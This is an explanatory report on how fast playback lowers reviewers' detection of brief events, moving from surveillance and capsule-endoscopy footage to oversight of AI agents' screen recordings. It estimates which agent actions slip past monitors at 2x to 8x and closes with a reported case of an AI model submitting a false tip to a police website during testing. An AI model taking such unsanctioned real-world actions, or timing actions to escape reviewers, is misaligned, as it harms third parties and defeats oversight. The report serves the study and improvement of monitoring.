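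Prior knowledge may have mattered more than speed. For a clip about the Apollo 11 astronauts, 79% of participants chose the right summary, compared with 43% for a clip about the Battle of Concord. Participants could easily tell that the battle clip showed the American Revolutionary War, but they had to know which battle it was to answer correctly. A few glimpses of a spacesuit suggest a moon landing to someone who knows the story. A reviewer who knows what usually happens in a car park can fill in the gaps in the same way, but will be wrong when something unusual happens.

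### What viewers miss at normal speed

Viewers also miss events at normal speed, so speed does not cause every miss during a fast review. Hillstrom and colleagues describe a series of British experiments from the late 1960s and 1970s, most of them by Tickner and Poulton. In one, people watched up to 16 television screens showing scenes in and around a prison and looked for specified events, such as someone throwing an object or parking in a certain place.

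Watching four screens at 1x covers as much footage per hour as watching one screen at 4x, so the experiment can be read as a test of another way to save time.

| Screens watched at 1x | Hours of footage covered per hour | Events detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 84% |
| 9 | 9 | 76% |
| 16 | 16 | 59% to 63% |

An event shown on one of several screens stays visible for its full duration, but the viewer may be looking elsewhere, whereas fast playback lets the viewer watch the right picture but leaves less time to see the event. The prison results show that people can detect every specified event on a single screen at normal speed, at least under the conditions tested. They do not show whether using several screens or fast playback is better, and they give no reason to expect the same percentages at 4x or 16x.

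Detection depended heavily on how much was happening on the screens. In an earlier study with almost no movement, viewers watching all 16 screens missed only 3% of moving targets. Experience helped in familiar surroundings. Prison guards detected 87% of events inside the prison, while people without that experience detected just over 70%.

In another experiment, people watched footage for four hours with a single ten-minute break, and their performance improved over time, although studies usually find that detection declines during a long watch. The viewers were new to the work and apparently still learning what their targets looked like, so learning may have hidden any decline. Hillstrom and colleagues knew of no other study that had looked for such a decline in people reviewing surveillance footage.

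The slow pace of events on screen may have helped these viewers. Hillstrom and colleagues list several conditions that make it hard to stay vigilant, including unpredictable timing, having to compare the screen with a remembered target, and information that arrives quickly. They judge that reviewing surveillance footage involves all of these conditions except fast-arriving information. Fast-forwarding adds that condition, along with the losses that other vigilance studies have found at high event rates. The four-hour result is therefore not evidence that people could maintain their performance for four hours at 8x.

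Slower playback also cannot fix every kind of error. In one experiment that Hillstrom and colleagues cite, people tried to match someone in car park footage to a photograph and could study a still frame for as long as they liked. Only about 30% of their answers were correct, perhaps because the camera pointed down from a height of six metres. With high-quality, close-up colour footage, the figure rose to 56%. In another study, viewers judged familiar people correctly more than 90% of the time, even in poor footage, compared with 56% for strangers.

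Finding a stranger in moving footage requires searching as well as matching. In *Visual search performance in 'CCTV' and mobile phone-like video footage*, Mileva, Hancock and Langton (2021) note that earlier research found this task difficult and accuracy low. Better reference material may help more than a change of speed. In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, Mileva and Burton (2019) found that searchers were more accurate when given several photographs of the person instead of one. Videos of the person and biographical details did not improve accuracy. Hillstrom and colleagues report a similar benefit from photographs that show the person in the clothes they wear in the footage.

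### Checking that 1x is real time

Surveillance footage played at 1x may not run in real time, a problem that most lecture videos do not have. Amped Software's *How Do I Adjust the Playback Speed of a Video* (2021) explains that cameras often save footage in proprietary formats, which can make the recorded frame rate difficult to determine. The company's review program, Amped Replay, reads the frame rate declared in the file and lets users change the playback speed with a slider.

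If a camera recorded 5 frames per second but the file is marked as 25, the player's normal setting shows the footage at 5x. Choosing 4x then raises the true speed to 20x. Many cameras print the time on the picture, so the reviewer can check the true speed by comparing that clock with a watch. If the clock advances 50 seconds during 10 seconds of viewing, the true speed is 5x.

An unnoticed error in playback speed can change what a reviewer thinks happened. Amped Software's *Playback Speed of a Video Can Affect the Interpretation of the Events* (2021) gives the example of a burglary investigation in which an orange car speeds through a parking lot, then rapidly turns back. The car seems suspicious, but a driver calmly looking for the exit and turning around could look the same in footage that plays too fast. Reviewers should watch the passage at its true speed before deciding that someone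 ran, hesitated or reacted suddenly.

Official advice on playback speed is much less specific for surveillance footage than for capsule endoscopy. Hillstrom and colleagues advised the Home Office on matters such as briefing, training and lighting. They suggested that reviewers work alone and take short breaks when they choose, but set no maximum playback speed. A limit in images per second, like the one for capsule recordings, would also be hard to apply to cameras with different frame rates. For example, a limit of 10 images per second would allow 2x playback of footage recorded at 5 frames per second, but only 0.4x playback of footage recorded at 25.

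### Why the gist is not enough

Suppose a reviewer watches an hour of footage from a shop at 64x, which takes 56 seconds. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second and the player shows 30 per second, about 1,700 images appear on the screen. Hundreds of them show customers looking at shelves, queuing and paying, so the reviewer can easily describe what happened in general.

Suppose a customer takes one second to slip something into a pocket. At 64x, the displayed images were recorded 2.1 seconds apart, so there is a 47% chance that one of them shows the act. The chance is 94% at 32x and 12% at 256x. An image that shows the theft stays on the screen for a thirtieth of a second. The reviewer could summarize the hour equally well whether or not the theft appeared on the screen.

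Hillstrom and colleagues draw a similar distinction for footage with a low frame rate. Missing frames should matter little when an action is slow or a target appears in more than a few frames, but they will certainly reduce detection when the action is fast or the target appears briefly. This also limits what can be concluded from the Waldo experiment, because the cartoon figure walked through the scene, whereas a theft may consist of one hand movement. At 20x, a half-second movement has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one displayed image.

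Even when every frame is shown, people can follow a scene without noticing its details. Hillstrom and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched film clips containing continuity errors, such as a scarf that an actor wore in one shot but not in the next. The viewers were told to report every error they could find, but they noticed only about 22%. Presumably most of them could still have explained what was happening in the clips.

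In a study of real surveillance footage, both novices and experienced operators could often tell that someone was about to become violent, but they were less able to recognize the lead-up to theft or criminal damage. A reviewer who slows down whenever a scene looks tense may therefore catch most fights and still miss thefts. Adaptive fast-forward, in which software changes the playback speed, may have the same problem if it responds only to large movements.

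A quick first viewing might make a slower second one less reliable. In an experiment by Bruner and Potter, people saw blurred pictures gradually come into focus. Starting with an extremely blurred version made it harder to recognize the picture later, apparently because people held on to their first guesses. Someone who decided at 16x that a man was returning a bag to its owner may see the same thing at 1x, even if the man was stealing it. When a passage matters, it would be safer to have a colleague watch it at 1x without first seeing the fast version or knowing what the first reviewer thought.

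## Changing speed within a recording

At a fixed playback speed, a minute without activity takes as long to watch as a minute with activity. Adaptive fast-forward plays uneventful stretches quickly and slows down where something happens.

Suppose a 60-minute recording has 45 idle minutes and 15 active ones. Playing the idle part at 16x takes 2.8 minutes and playing the active part at 1.5x takes 10, for a total of just under 13 minutes and an average speed of about 4.7x. Playing the whole recording at 4.7x would take the same time, but a 2-second event in the active part would stay on the screen for 0.43 seconds, about a third of the 1.33 seconds it gets at 1.5x.

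This works only if the software recognizes the event as part of the active part of the recording. If it treats the event as idle time, the exposure time is 0.125 seconds, less than a third of what it would be at the fixed speed.

### How software chooses the speed

The simplest rule is idle skipping, which compares each frame with the one before and leaves out those that haven't changed. An idle computer screen can produce identical frames, and removing them hides only how long the wait lasted. But a clock or a blinking cursor keeps changing a few pixels, so the software has to ignore changes below some threshold. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, an error message 300 pixels wide and 20 high covers 0.3% of the picture. With a threshold of 0.5%, the player would skip the frame where the message appears, and if the message vanished before the next large change, the reviewer would never see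 it.

Other rules set the speed by the amount of motion. Cheng, Luo and colleagues, in *SmartPlayer*, a 2009 design for a video player, first divide the video into shots by looking for sudden changes in colour. The software then estimates how far each pixel moves between frames and averages the results. Footage with almost no motion plays at 16x, and footage with as much motion as the busiest training clips plays at 1x. If the speed falls in a straight line between these limits, the rule is:

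speed = 16 − 15 × (average motion / maximum motion)

A passage with half the maximum motion would play at 8.5x. The player changes speed gradually and never skips anything, because the ten people the designers observed preferred gradual changes and wanted to see everything on a first viewing.

Motion is harder to follow when the moving things are finely detailed, so Peker and Divakaran (2004), in *Adaptive Fast Playback-Based Video Skimming Using a Compressed-Domain Visual Complexity Measure*, measure motion and detail together. For example, if stripes repeat every 10 pixels and move 2 pixels per frame, each point on the screen goes from light to dark and back every five frames, or five times a second at 25 frames per second. At 6x it would do so 30 times a second, which is about the fastest flicker people can see. The software combines such rates across the picture into one number and sets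 the playback speed in inverse proportion to it.

This estimates how fast people can watch a passage, not how important the passage is, and Peker and Divakaran don't claim otherwise. They do say that their method eliminates the risk of losing important segments, but that is true only in the sense that every segment still plays. Viewers can still miss an event that appears on the screen.

A third approach slows down when frames bring new information. Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues, in *Learning a Visual Attention Model for Adaptive Fast-Forward in Video Surveillance* (2012), describe a version that members of the same group published in 2011. It measures the information gained between successive frames with the symmetric Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In its general form, the divergence between distributions P and Q is:

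D(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of each possible value in the two distributions, and α sets how much weight rare values get. D(P, Q) is zero when the distributions are identical. The symmetric version combines D(P, Q) with D(Q, P), so the order of the frames makes no difference.

A simple version might compare only the shares of dark and bright pixels. With α = ½, the formula becomes −2 ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is already symmetric. Suppose a frame is 90% dark and 10% bright. If a white window opens and makes the next frame half bright, the divergence is 0.22. If a few words appear and raise the bright share to 10.1%, the divergence is 0.000003. A player using this number would slow down for the window but play the words at high speed. A working system needs more detailed statistics, because a person walking through a scene might not change these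 shares.

Höferlin and colleagues summarize how the motion and information rules performed on four surveillance clips from the 2011 paper's user study. Both rules worked on two airport clips. When the researchers added random noise to one of them, the motion rule failed, presumably because flickering pixels look like movement, but the information rule still worked. Neither rule could adapt the speed of a dark, low-contrast clip filmed at night.

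Their own alternative predicts where people will look. They recorded 36,717 points where nine people's eyes rested while watching outdoor footage. They trained a model on 70% of these points and slowed playback when the model predicted that much of the picture would attract attention. This worked on all four clips, including the one filmed at night, but the comparison measured only how well the speed followed visible activity. The 2011 user study was qualitative, so there is no hit rate for any of these rules. A model of what attracts the eye is also likely to speed through whatever people tend to overlook.

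The rule can also depend on language. Kurihara calculates viewing time for a film of length L as:

viewing time = rL/Sₘ + (1 − r)L/Sₛ

Here r is the share of the film without speech or subtitles, Sₘ is the speed for that part, and Sₛ is the speed for the rest. In 15 films, r averaged 58%.

Ten volunteers watched part of a children's cartoon and judged the highest speeds they could follow. Curves fitted to their answers suggest that half could follow speech at 1.55x, subtitles at 5.9x and pictures alone at 11.1x. The last figure is extrapolated, because seven of the ten had not reached their limit at 10x, the fastest speed offered. Reading the subtitles instead of listening would cut viewing time by 85.5%. For someone who listens to an average film, the formula gives a total speed of only 3.1x, with 84% of the viewing time spent on dialogue. Kurihara did not test what the volunteers had understood.

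This rule suits films better than screen recordings, because a narrator may fall silent while the agent does something important, and the player would then speed through it.

### Why viewers distrust automatic speed changes

In *ElasticPlay*, Jin, Song and Yatani (2017) had ten office workers try several ways to watch videos in a third or two thirds of their normal length. Two methods varied the speed automatically, based on the beat of the soundtrack or the amount of motion. Participants found the changes inconsistent, especially during speech, and worried that they could not tell what the software was doing. They also found it exhausting to choose what to skip by hand, and often landed in the middle of a sentence.

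ElasticPlay instead lets viewers set a time budget with a slider and shows which shots it will shorten or drop. It limits speech to 1.5x and everything else to 6x, and drops the least important shots if the video still doesn't fit. Twelve people used a five-point scale to rate their comfort with shortened versions of two instructional videos.

| Method | Two thirds of normal length | One third of normal length |
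|---|---|---|
| One fixed speed | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Dropping shots only | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Dropping shots and changing speed | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Viewers rated a fixed speed as comfortable as the other methods at 1.5x but much less comfortable at 3x. Varying the speed as well as dropping shots improved the ratings only slightly over dropping shots alone. The ratings do not measure how much viewers noticed, and all the viewers had already watched the full videos.

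One participant was still afraid of missing something after seeing all the important points in a summary. In a later test, most of the ten people in the laboratory started with a generous time budget and reduced it as they watched.

Their caution makes sense because ElasticPlay scores a shot's importance by how closely it resembles web images that match the video's title. This could work for a video about making a sandwich, but in a recording titled "Agent books a hotel", the shots most worth reviewing might have nothing to do with hotels.

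### Removing or marking images in capsule recordings

The best evidence on whether viewers find what matters when software assists them comes from capsule endoscopy. *Use of rapid reading software to reduce capsule endoscopy reading times* (Beg, Wronska and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of Omni Mode, which removes images it identifies as duplicates. Doctors at nine European centres first read recordings with every image included. Each recording then went to a different, randomly chosen centre, where a doctor read it in Omni Mode.

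Reading every image took an average of 42.5 minutes, and Omni Mode cut this by 24.6 minutes, or 58%. The 40% given in the paper's conclusion does not match these figures. Of the 2,127 lesions that the study identified, doctors missed 647 when they read every image and 539 in Omni Mode. The clinical conclusions did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Removing duplicates therefore saved a lot of time without a measurable loss of accuracy. Many misses in Omni Mode were probably due to the readers rather than the software, since doctors missed even more when they saw every image. These totals overstate the accuracy of both methods because they exclude lesions that both readers missed. Readers using Omni Mode found about 63% of the lesions found in normal mode, and readers using normal mode found 59% of those found in Omni Mode. These percentages are fairer estimates of the hit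 rates, though still too high if the two readers tended to miss the same lesions.

Software can also keep the whole recording and mark what looks suspicious. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, tested SEE-AI, an open-source model that draws boxes around possible lesions. Two experienced doctors read 249 recordings from six hospitals. For each recording, one doctor used the marked video and the other used the unmarked one, and they swapped roles halfway through the set.

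| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions detected, of 1,550 | 86.4% | 98.8% |
| Angioectasias detected, of 92 | 60.9% | 96.7% |
| Average reading time | 17.9 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

The gain was largest for angioectasias (abnormal blood vessels). Reading time fell by less than a quarter, because the doctors still went through the entire video by hand. The software drew about 1,470 boxes per recording, and 63% of them did not contain a confirmed lesion. The doctors rejected nearly all of these, but less experienced readers might not.

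The doctors using the marked videos found no lesions that the software had failed to mark. The software may have marked nearly everything, since the researchers had set it to draw a box even when its confidence was low, or the doctors may have stopped searching outside the boxes. Toth and Koulaouzidis (2026), in *Open‐Source Artificial Intelligence in Small‐Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, raise the second possibility and ask for studies of whether readers still find lesions in unmarked passages. They also point out that the reading times exclude the hour or so it took to prepare each marked video. Much of that is computer time, so it delays the result more than it occupies the doctor.

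Other studies also report higher detection with AI. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) describes an international study in which AI raised detection from 76.3% to 96.1%, with an average reading time of only 203 seconds. Pooled results in *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* show a smaller gain, from 86.0% to 92.4%. They also show a large drop in specificity, the share of normal cases correctly identified as normal, from 99.8% without AI to 53.7% with it.

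Developers of medical software know what lesions look like, and SEE-AI's training set included more than 12,000 images of them. Most reviewers of screen recordings lack this advantage, and a rule based on motion or changed pixels uses no information about what the target looks like.

### Important events that change few pixels

Adaptive fast-forward typically fails when an important event barely changes the picture. Suppose an agent changes a document from private to public, and the only visible sign is a small toggle sliding across. Even if the moving part filled 2% of the screen and moved as fast as the whole picture does in the busiest footage, the straight-line motion rule would play it at 15.7x. An animated advertisement that filled half the screen could slow playback to 8.5x.

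These misses are likely to recur when a second reviewer uses the same adaptive rule, because both reviewers see the switch for an eighth of a second. A second viewing helps more at a fixed speed, where the two reviewers may miss different things.

Whether adaptive fast-forward beats a fixed speed therefore depends on how often the rule slows down for important events. In the 60-minute example, suppose the reviewer would notice 90% of 2-second events at 1.5x, 70% at 4.7x and 20% at 16x (invented rates). The adaptive method finds more events than the fixed 4.7x speed only if the software plays at least 72% of the important ones at 1.5x. A rule that reliably detects people in a car park might reach that threshold there but fall short on footage of a screen full of text.

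### Reducing the risk

The most direct remedy is to lower the maximum speed. The table shows how much review time this would add in the 60-minute example, with the active part still played at 1.5x.

| Idle part | Total viewing time | Average speed | Exposure of a 2-second event in the idle part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 10 min | 6x | None |
| 16x | 12.8 min | 4.7x | 0.125 s |
| 8x | 15.6 min | 3.8x | 0.25 s |
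| 4x | 21.3 min | 2.8x | 0.5 s |

Playing the idle part at 16x instead of skipping it adds less than three minutes of viewing time. Slowing from 16x to 8x adds another period of less than three minutes, and slowing to 4x adds nearly six more. For this recording, 8x is a sensible compromise, although a quarter of a second is still too short to read a message.

Slowing down a little early also helps, because an event may begin before the large change that triggers the slowdown. To slow down early, the software has to analyse the recording in advance. If the recording has 30 active stretches, playing the five seconds before and after each one at 1.5x instead of 16x adds three minutes of viewing.

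Reviewers also need a way to control the speed themselves. Cheng and colleagues' prototype had a key that returned playback to 1x immediately. But a reviewer who takes half a second to react at 16x has passed eight seconds of the recording, so the key should also rewind it.

A speed indicator can show viewers when to be careful, but it can also distract them from the footage. Kurzhals had participants compare a dial in the corner, a frame that changed colour and bands of distortion like those on a fast-forwarded videotape. Ratings of usefulness, strain and distraction did not differ significantly between the three. Forty percent of participants preferred the dial, 36% the distortion and 24% the frame. Some complained that the dial drew their eyes away from the scene, that the frame seemed to blink, or that the distortion made them notice speed changes too late. Kurzhals did not measure whether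 any indicator caused viewers to miss events.

Spot checks can reveal what the rule gets wrong. In the example, watching a random tenth of the idle part at 1.5x takes three minutes. This has about a 10% chance of including any particular brief event, so it will probably miss an error in a single recording. But over 20 recordings with one wrongly classified event each, the chance that the checks include at least one is 88%. A reviewer who finds one can lower the threshold or the maximum speed for all the recordings.

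## Estimating what is missed in agent screen recordings at two to eight times speed

At 2x, someone reviewing an agent screen recording will probably notice nearly everything that stays up for six seconds or more, but will miss at least a third of the dialogs that appear for only 1.5 seconds. At 4x they will probably miss most of those dialogs, and at 8x nearly all of them. A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found several in which people judged the work of computer-using agents, but none that compared their accuracy at different playback speeds, so these figures are estimates from an assumed curve. Experiments on other material can partly check that curve.

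### What current tools record

Companies that run web browsers for agents often keep a replay of each session. According to Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)*, the company records every session as video by default, and its player offers playback speeds of 0.5x, 1x, 2x and 4x. Scrapeless' *session replay* lists 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x. Scrapeless deletes recordings after 15 days, so a reviewer who hears about a problem a month later cannot rewatch the session at a slower speed.

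Browserbase saves up to ten browser tabs as separate videos. If an agent keeps three tabs open for an hour, the reviewer may have three hours of video to watch, which takes 45 minutes at 4x. Whatever the playback speed, a reviewer who watches only the main tab will miss what happened in the other two.

Some replays are rebuilt from logged data instead of recorded as video. Browserless' *Session Replay* describes a system that stores changes to the page's underlying structure, along with mouse movements, clicks and typing, and uses them to rebuild the session at any playback speed. Kernel, which has an interest in the matter because it sells video replays, argues that rebuilt ones often miss key transitions. Browserbase, which has offered both kinds, also warns that rebuilt replays may be inaccurate and that some websites block them, and it is now phasing out its own. Cloudflare's *Session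 recording*, updated in September 2026, describes a similar debugging feature that is still in beta.

### How agent recordings differ from lectures and surveillance footage

A person filmed walking across a car park moves continuously, so a viewer who looks away for a moment can find them again. In a screen recording, one click can replace the whole page between two frames. Skipping frames does little harm in this case as long as the new page stays up longer than the gap between displayed frames. But the page changes without warning, and a small important detail does not stand out when everything on the screen changes at once.

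An agent's click may be invisible in a recording, because software can press a button without moving a pointer across the screen. The reviewer then sees only the result. The reviewers of fishing-boat footage at 16x, by contrast, could tell from the crew's hands and posture that an animal was coming. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by web agents, marked on each screenshot which element the agent had acted on. Without such marks, a reviewer has to work out what the agent clicked from what happened next.

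Agents also pause a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who tried an agent called Magentic-UI found the delays so annoying that they wanted to do something else while it worked. The page often doesn't change while the agent selects its next action. This is tedious to watch at 1x, but it helps a reviewer at higher speeds because the result of the last action stays on the screen for the whole wait.

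The length of a typical step is uncertain. The nearest figures come from *AgentHorizon*, for which Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected 850 recordings of long computer tasks, totalling 166 hours, or an average of 11.7 minutes each. Dividing that average by the median of 121 steps per task gives roughly 5.8 seconds per step. At that pace, each step lasts 2.9 seconds at 2x, 1.5 seconds at 4x and 0.7 seconds at 8x. However, people made these recordings, and a slow agent could easily take twice as long per step.

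Agent screen recordings usually have no narrator, so the limits on fast speech don't apply, but some interfaces show the agent's written plan next to its screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped people avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but the split screen forced them to divide their attention between the plan and the agent's actions. They watched in real time, and at 4x both halves of the screen would change four times as fast.

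### Continuous video or one screenshot per action

A continuous video shows everything that stayed on screen longer than the gap between frames, including things the agent never responded to. Many researchers record only one screenshot per action, and speeding up these recordings has quite different effects.

The recording misses a warning that appears and disappears between two screenshots. It is more likely to include a dialog that the agent had to answer, because most agents take a screenshot to decide where to click. An agent can also take a screenshot too early. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded, and they had to make replacement images by hand for their experiments.

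When a screenshot does capture a brief event, however, the reviewer can see it for as long as any other screenshot. Showing each of 121 screenshots from an 11.7-minute task for one second takes about two minutes, which is equivalent to a playback speed of about 5.8x. At that speed, a 1.5-second dialog would be visible for 0.26 seconds in a continuous video, but for a full second as a screenshot.

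Screenshots are better for reviewing what the agent saw and chose, and video is better for catching what happened between its decisions. Screenshots also omit the waits, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the agent waited a minute or clicked at once. For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues saved both, including high-resolution video of every task.

### How well people judge agents' work without time pressure

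Slow review is imperfect too, so estimates of the losses from faster playback need a realistic baseline. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is the closest one found. Twelve employees of a large technology company looked at finished Magentic-UI runs and decided whether the agent's answers were correct. Each person judged eight runs, half of which had wrong answers, using the agent's text and screenshots. They could also browse the web and had a loose limit of five minutes per run. They reviewed four runs in the ordinary display and four in a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

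| Display | Correct judgments | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 233 s |
| With requirements and assumptions | 77% | 221 s |

These percentages combine two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The published accuracies and times imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each display. They rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So even with about four minutes per run and still screenshots, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

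The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted an incorrect answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. Someone watching at 8x sees the overall process well but the details poorly, and so could easily make the same mistake.

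*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) suggests much higher accuracy. Nine graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a phone, and they could play a video of each run and step through its screenshots. Two to four students judged each of 931 runs, and any two agreed 88.4% of the time. If they all made errors equally often and independently, each was wrong about 6% of the time. The real error rate could be higher, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

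The tasks probably explain much of the difference. On a phone, the last screen often shows whether the task succeeded. AI judges in the study by Wang and colleagues were right 80.5% to 85.5% of the time when they saw only the final screenshot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that could not be judged from a single screenshot. An AI judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot of AgentHorizon tasks scored 49%, no better than guessing.

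One AgentHorizon recording shows how an error can stay in view for a long time and still be easy to overlook. The task was to design a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. The pentagon stayed on the canvas through recolouring and export, and each later step looked fine. It was on screen long enough to see at any speed from 1x to 8x, but to find the mistake, a reviewer had to remember that the instruction called for a triangle.

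*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They readily noticed a problem when the agent's faulty code caused a visible failure, but often missed it and remained highly confident when the code passed the available checks. Some did only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In a screen recording, a red error message is like the visible failure, and a wrong recipient in an email is like the defect that passed the checks.

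Careful review also takes far longer than watching. The company that checked the AgentHorizon recordings reported 1.7 hours per recording for the first review and another 1.2 for the second. These hours cover more than viewing. Watching an average recording once at 1x would take less than 12 minutes, and watching it at 4x would save only about nine minutes. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in each run, and the whole job took about 800 hours.

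A better display can also save time without reducing accuracy. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, using either a standard log viewer or a new one that separated different kinds of action. They took 145 seconds per question and got 80% right with the standard viewer, compared with 90 seconds and 93% with the new one. The sample is tiny, and the material was text, not video.

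### A hit-rate curve for agent recordings

The estimate assumes the equivalence rule, which means that only exposure time matters. For an event that stays on the reviewer's screen for t seconds, it takes:

hit rate = 0.95 × (1 − exp(−(t − 0.2)/0.5))

For exposures of 0.2 seconds or less, the hit rate is zero. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen to give a plausible shape:

- 0.2 seconds is the time a reviewer needs before noticing anything, about as long as the eye rests on one spot.
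- 0.95 is the highest possible hit rate, because people miss some events however long they last.
- 0.5 seconds is the time constant, which sets how quickly the hit rate rises. Every additional half-second of exposure removes 63% of the remaining gap between the hit rate and 95%.

For example, a confirmation dialog that appears for 1.5 seconds is visible for 0.75 seconds at 2x. Subtracting the first 0.2 seconds leaves 0.55 seconds, so the hit rate is 0.95 × (1 − exp(−0.55/0.5)), or 63%.

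The time constant is the hardest number to justify, so the table also gives results for a reviewer who needs twice as long.

| Event | Time constant | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-second dialog | 0.5 s | 88% | 63% | 28% | 0% |
| 1.5-second dialog | 1.0 s | 69% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| 6-second event | 0.5 s | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| 6-second event | 1.0 s | 95% | 89% | 69% | 40% |

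In both versions, a reviewer at 4x misses most of the 1.5-second dialogs, and a reviewer at 2x still finds about nine in ten of the 6-second events. Going from 1x to 2x lowers the detection rate by 25 to 29 percentage points for the dialogs but by at most 6 for the longer events.

Other conclusions depend on the assumed time constant. At 8x, a reviewer finds most of the 6-second events if the constant is 0.5 seconds but misses most of them if it is 1.0. The same is true of the dialogs at 2x. It is also unclear whether 4x is acceptable for 6-second events, since the miss rate could be 12%, which might be tolerable, or 31%, which probably isn't.

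The zeros at 8x are less certain than they look, because both versions use the same 0.2-second minimum and the dialog is visible for 0.19 seconds at that speed. If the minimum were 0.1 seconds, the estimates would be 15% and 8%, so "very few" is a fairer description than "none".

Recordings usually contain both short and long events, and the overall hit rate depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a reviewer should notice ten 1.5-second dialogs and ten 6-second events. With a time constant of 0.5 seconds, the reviewer finds about 18 of the 20 at 1x, 16 at 2x, 12 at 4x and 6 at 8x. With a time constant of 1.0 seconds, the reviewer finds about 16, 13, 8 and 4. The overall hit rate at 4x is therefore between 42% and 58%, but more than three quarters of the events found are the long ones. If the harmful actions are mostly brief, the overall hit rate will overstate the share of them that the reviewer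 finds.

For recordings made of screenshots, t is how long the reviewer looks at each image. With a time constant of 0.5 seconds, the curve gives 43% at half a second per image, 76% at one second and 92% at two seconds. With a time constant of 1.0 seconds, it gives 25%, 52% and 79%. These figures apply only to events that a screenshot captured.

### How much text a reviewer can read

A reviewer who needs to know what a message says must have time to read it as well as notice it. At four words a second, or 240 a minute, a reviewer can read 20 words of a message that stays on screen for 5 seconds at 1x, but only 5 words at 4x. This reading speed is a round number for ordinary prose and, like the numbers in the curve, an assumption.

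Even that is generous, because the reviewer has to find the message before reading it. The last two rows of the table include half a second for this. The bottom row also assumes a reading speed of two words a second, which may be more realistic for commands, file names and web addresses.

| | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | 5 s | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | 0.6 s |
| Words read if reading starts at once | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
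| Words read after half a second of searching | 18 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The same, at two words a second | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose the message is "Anyone with this link can now view and edit this document", and a reviewer takes half a second to find it. At 2x, they have time to read as far as "view and", which is enough to understand that the document is no longer private. At 4x, they get only as far as "Anyone with this", which is too little to tell what the message means.

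The hit-rate curve greatly overstates detection of events that the reviewer must read to recognize. It gives an 88% chance of noticing a 6-second message at 4x, but the reviewer has only 1.5 seconds to read it, enough for six words at best.

Familiar messages are an exception. Someone who has seen the same "Delete this file?" dialog many times can recognize it from its shape and buttons, and may not notice that it names a different file this time.

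Reviewers don't read everything on the screen, even at 1x. If a web page contains 400 words and the agent moves on after 5.8 seconds, the reviewer has time to read about 23 of them at 1x and six at 4x. Detection depends on whether those few words are the relevant ones. On an unfamiliar page, faster playback leaves less time to work out where to look.

### An example: the false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

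The tip was submitted on 18 July, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records with a spam label. The site had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and calls the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal.

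An action like this is a useful test for the estimate because several things appear on the screen for different lengths of time. The timings below are invented, and the example does not assume that anyone recorded or reviewed the real incident. Suppose an agent spends 18 seconds on a tip form, and the finished 30-word message is visible for the last 6. After the agent submits the form, a thank-you notice appears for 1.5 seconds before the agent opens another page. The percentages use a time constant of 0.5 seconds.

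| What the reviewer could notice | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form (18 s) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| The finished message (6 s) | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Words of the message read, of 30 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| The thank-you notice (1.5 s) | 88% | 63% | 28% | 0% |

At 8x, the reviewer still has a 93% chance of noticing that the agent was using a form. But an agent told to try out tasks on web pages will fill in many forms, most of them harmless. To see that this one is different, the reviewer has to realize that the site belongs to the police, that the agent has no real information about a murder, and that it sent the form instead of stopping. The thank-you notice shows that the form was sent, but a reviewer at 4x will probably miss it.

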